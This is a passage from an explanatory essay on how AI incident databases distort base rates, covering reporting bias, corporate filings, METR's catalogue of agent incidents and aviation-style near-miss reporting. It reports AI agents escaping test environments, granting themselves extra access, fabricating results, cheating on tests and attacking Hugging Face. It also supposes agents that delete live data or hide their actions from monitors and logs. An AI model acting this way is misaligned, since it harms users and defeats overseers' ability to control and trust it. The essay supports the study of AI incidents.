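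A database can also reveal a pattern that a company's account of one incident obscures. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face an "outlier scenario". Two months before the attack, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, these included escapes from test environments, agents giving themselves extra access, and fabricated results. These cases, like OpenAI's own training data, suggest that its agents' willingness to break out was not a rare coincidence.

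Databases also supply base rates, which a Bayesian calculation can use as starting odds. Base rates cannot show what caused a particular incident. Even if permissions errors caused 70 of the last 100 deletions, the one under investigation may have had another cause. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn editors that a link between two related incidents does not prove they had the same cause.

A base rate also depends on what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused many families of tax fraud. Paeth and colleagues discuss the scandal as a single incident, though each family's case could have been counted separately. Car accidents involving the same model and system can have separate entries. A simple count of records may therefore give one collision as much weight as the whole scandal.

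### How reporting bias changes the shares

Suppose a database holds 30 records of misuse, in which people used AI to do harm, and 10 of malfunction. Misuse appears to make up 75% of incidents. But suppose half of all misuse reaches the database and only a tenth of malfunctions do, perhaps because victims of fraud complain publicly while companies fix faults quietly. Dividing each count by its reporting rate gives true totals of 60 cases of misuse and 100 malfunctions.

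| Kind of incident | Records | Share of records | Reporting rate | True number | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 30 | 75% | 50% | 60 | 37.5% |
| Malfunction | 10 | 25% | 10% | 100 | 62.5% |

The shares depend only on the ratio between the two reporting rates. With rates of 5% and 1%, there would be 600 cases of misuse and 1,000 malfunctions, but the shares would be the same. An investigator therefore needs to know only how much more likely one kind is to reach the database, not how many incidents are missing. In this example, malfunctions are the majority if misuse is more than three times as likely as malfunction to be reported. If nobody knows whether the ratio is above or below three, an investigator cannot tell from the database which kind is more common.

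Small differences at each stage of reporting can add up to large differences in which incidents reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get it to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each stage and another has a 60% chance, about 26% of the first kind reach the database but only about 5% of the second.

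The causes recorded in an incident database can be wrong even when no incident is missing. Suppose 100 agents have deleted live data, half because of training changes and half because of permissions errors. If companies blame permissions in 30 of the 50 training cases and journalists repeat the claim, the database will show 80 permissions errors and 20 training changes. An investigator who uses 80% as the base rate for permissions errors, and then gives weight to the company's statement in a new case, counts companies' tendency to blame permissions twice. It would be safer to count only cases in which someone outside the company examined the cause, even if few remain.

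Rising incident counts are also ambiguous, because they may reflect wider use or more press attention. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They also estimated that conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the share of those conversations with bad responses fell from 60% to about a third, even as the total number of bad responses rose. The figures are rough and assume that OpenAI's published data hold for other companies' chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% weight to their conclusion that the rate fell as use grew, and 32% to the possibility that the data could not settle the trend.

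### What the public record leaves out

Listed companies have to tell investors about important events, so their filings may record incidents that journalists missed or covered thinly. To test how often known incidents appear in these filings, Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States and searched each company's main securities filings from the 12 months after the incident.

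Only four incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings, or five after the researchers rechecked their borderline cases. Counting filings that mentioned only a related legal consequence brought the total to seven. For 278 others, the filings contained general language about the same type of technology or harm, and for 84 of those the language matched both. The incidents that appeared tended to be expensive or to have led to legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm.

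The judgements behind these numbers were fairly consistent overall, with a kappa of 0.73 in a second round of independent coding. But agreement on the legal-consequence category was no better than chance, so the researchers treat seven as an upper limit. They also read all the relevant filings for 40 randomly chosen incidents and found nothing their searches had missed.

The study does not show that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors, and US law had no general duty to report AI incidents during the period. The study also does not measure how many incidents the database is missing, because every case the researchers checked was already in it. A company's filings will rarely help an investigator confirm or add to an account of an incident, and an incident's absence from them is weak evidence that it did not happen.

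METR had better access for its Frontier Risk Report, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information and their most capable internal models. However, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* attributes only two of the 44 incidents to companies that shared them anonymously. It attributes 24 to public documents and 18 to METR's own tests of models that companies had shared.

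Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have published more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's. The 18 cases from METR's tests are also unrepresentative, because METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and included the ones that looked most interesting on a quick review.

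METR also warns that companies may have failed to catch or report far more severe incidents. None of the 44 incidents in the catalogue involved an agent taking effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, but an agent that had successfully hidden its actions would be unlikely to appear there.

### Near misses and confidential reports

Aviation has a partial remedy for missing reports. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe events, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

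The system grew out of a crash in December 1974. TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington Dulles, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew and the controllers had understood a clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Near misses give earlier warning, and they can also help separate causes that always appear together in completed accidents. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete live data at 50 customers, and only one of them has a token broad enough to allow it. A database of harms would include only that case, and the obvious fault would be the token. Near-miss reports would add the other 49, in which the agent tried but its permissions stopped it. They would show that a broad token does not explain the attempts. If the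 attempts became more frequent after a training update, the reports would also support an account like the dismissed dental engineer's.

Current AI databases would probably miss most of those 49, because the AI Incident Database usually leaves out events that a built-in safeguard stopped. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

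People choose whether to submit confidential reports, so the number of reports can give only a minimum for how often something happens. Removing names also prevents later investigators from asking the witness follow-up questions. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are therefore better for finding hazards than for settling a dispute about one event.

AI companies would also find it harder than airlines to keep a report anonymous. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a description of what an agent did could identify the company, and perhaps the team. A regulator's promise not to impose penalties would do little to reassure an engineer who fears dismissal.

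In December 2025, the Future Society, a non-profit, called for a US national database to which companies could report AI incidents (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). Company reports could fill some of the gaps left by news coverage, but each company would still choose how to explain its own failures. If staff could also report in confidence to a body outside the company, investigators would at least learn when the two accounts differed.
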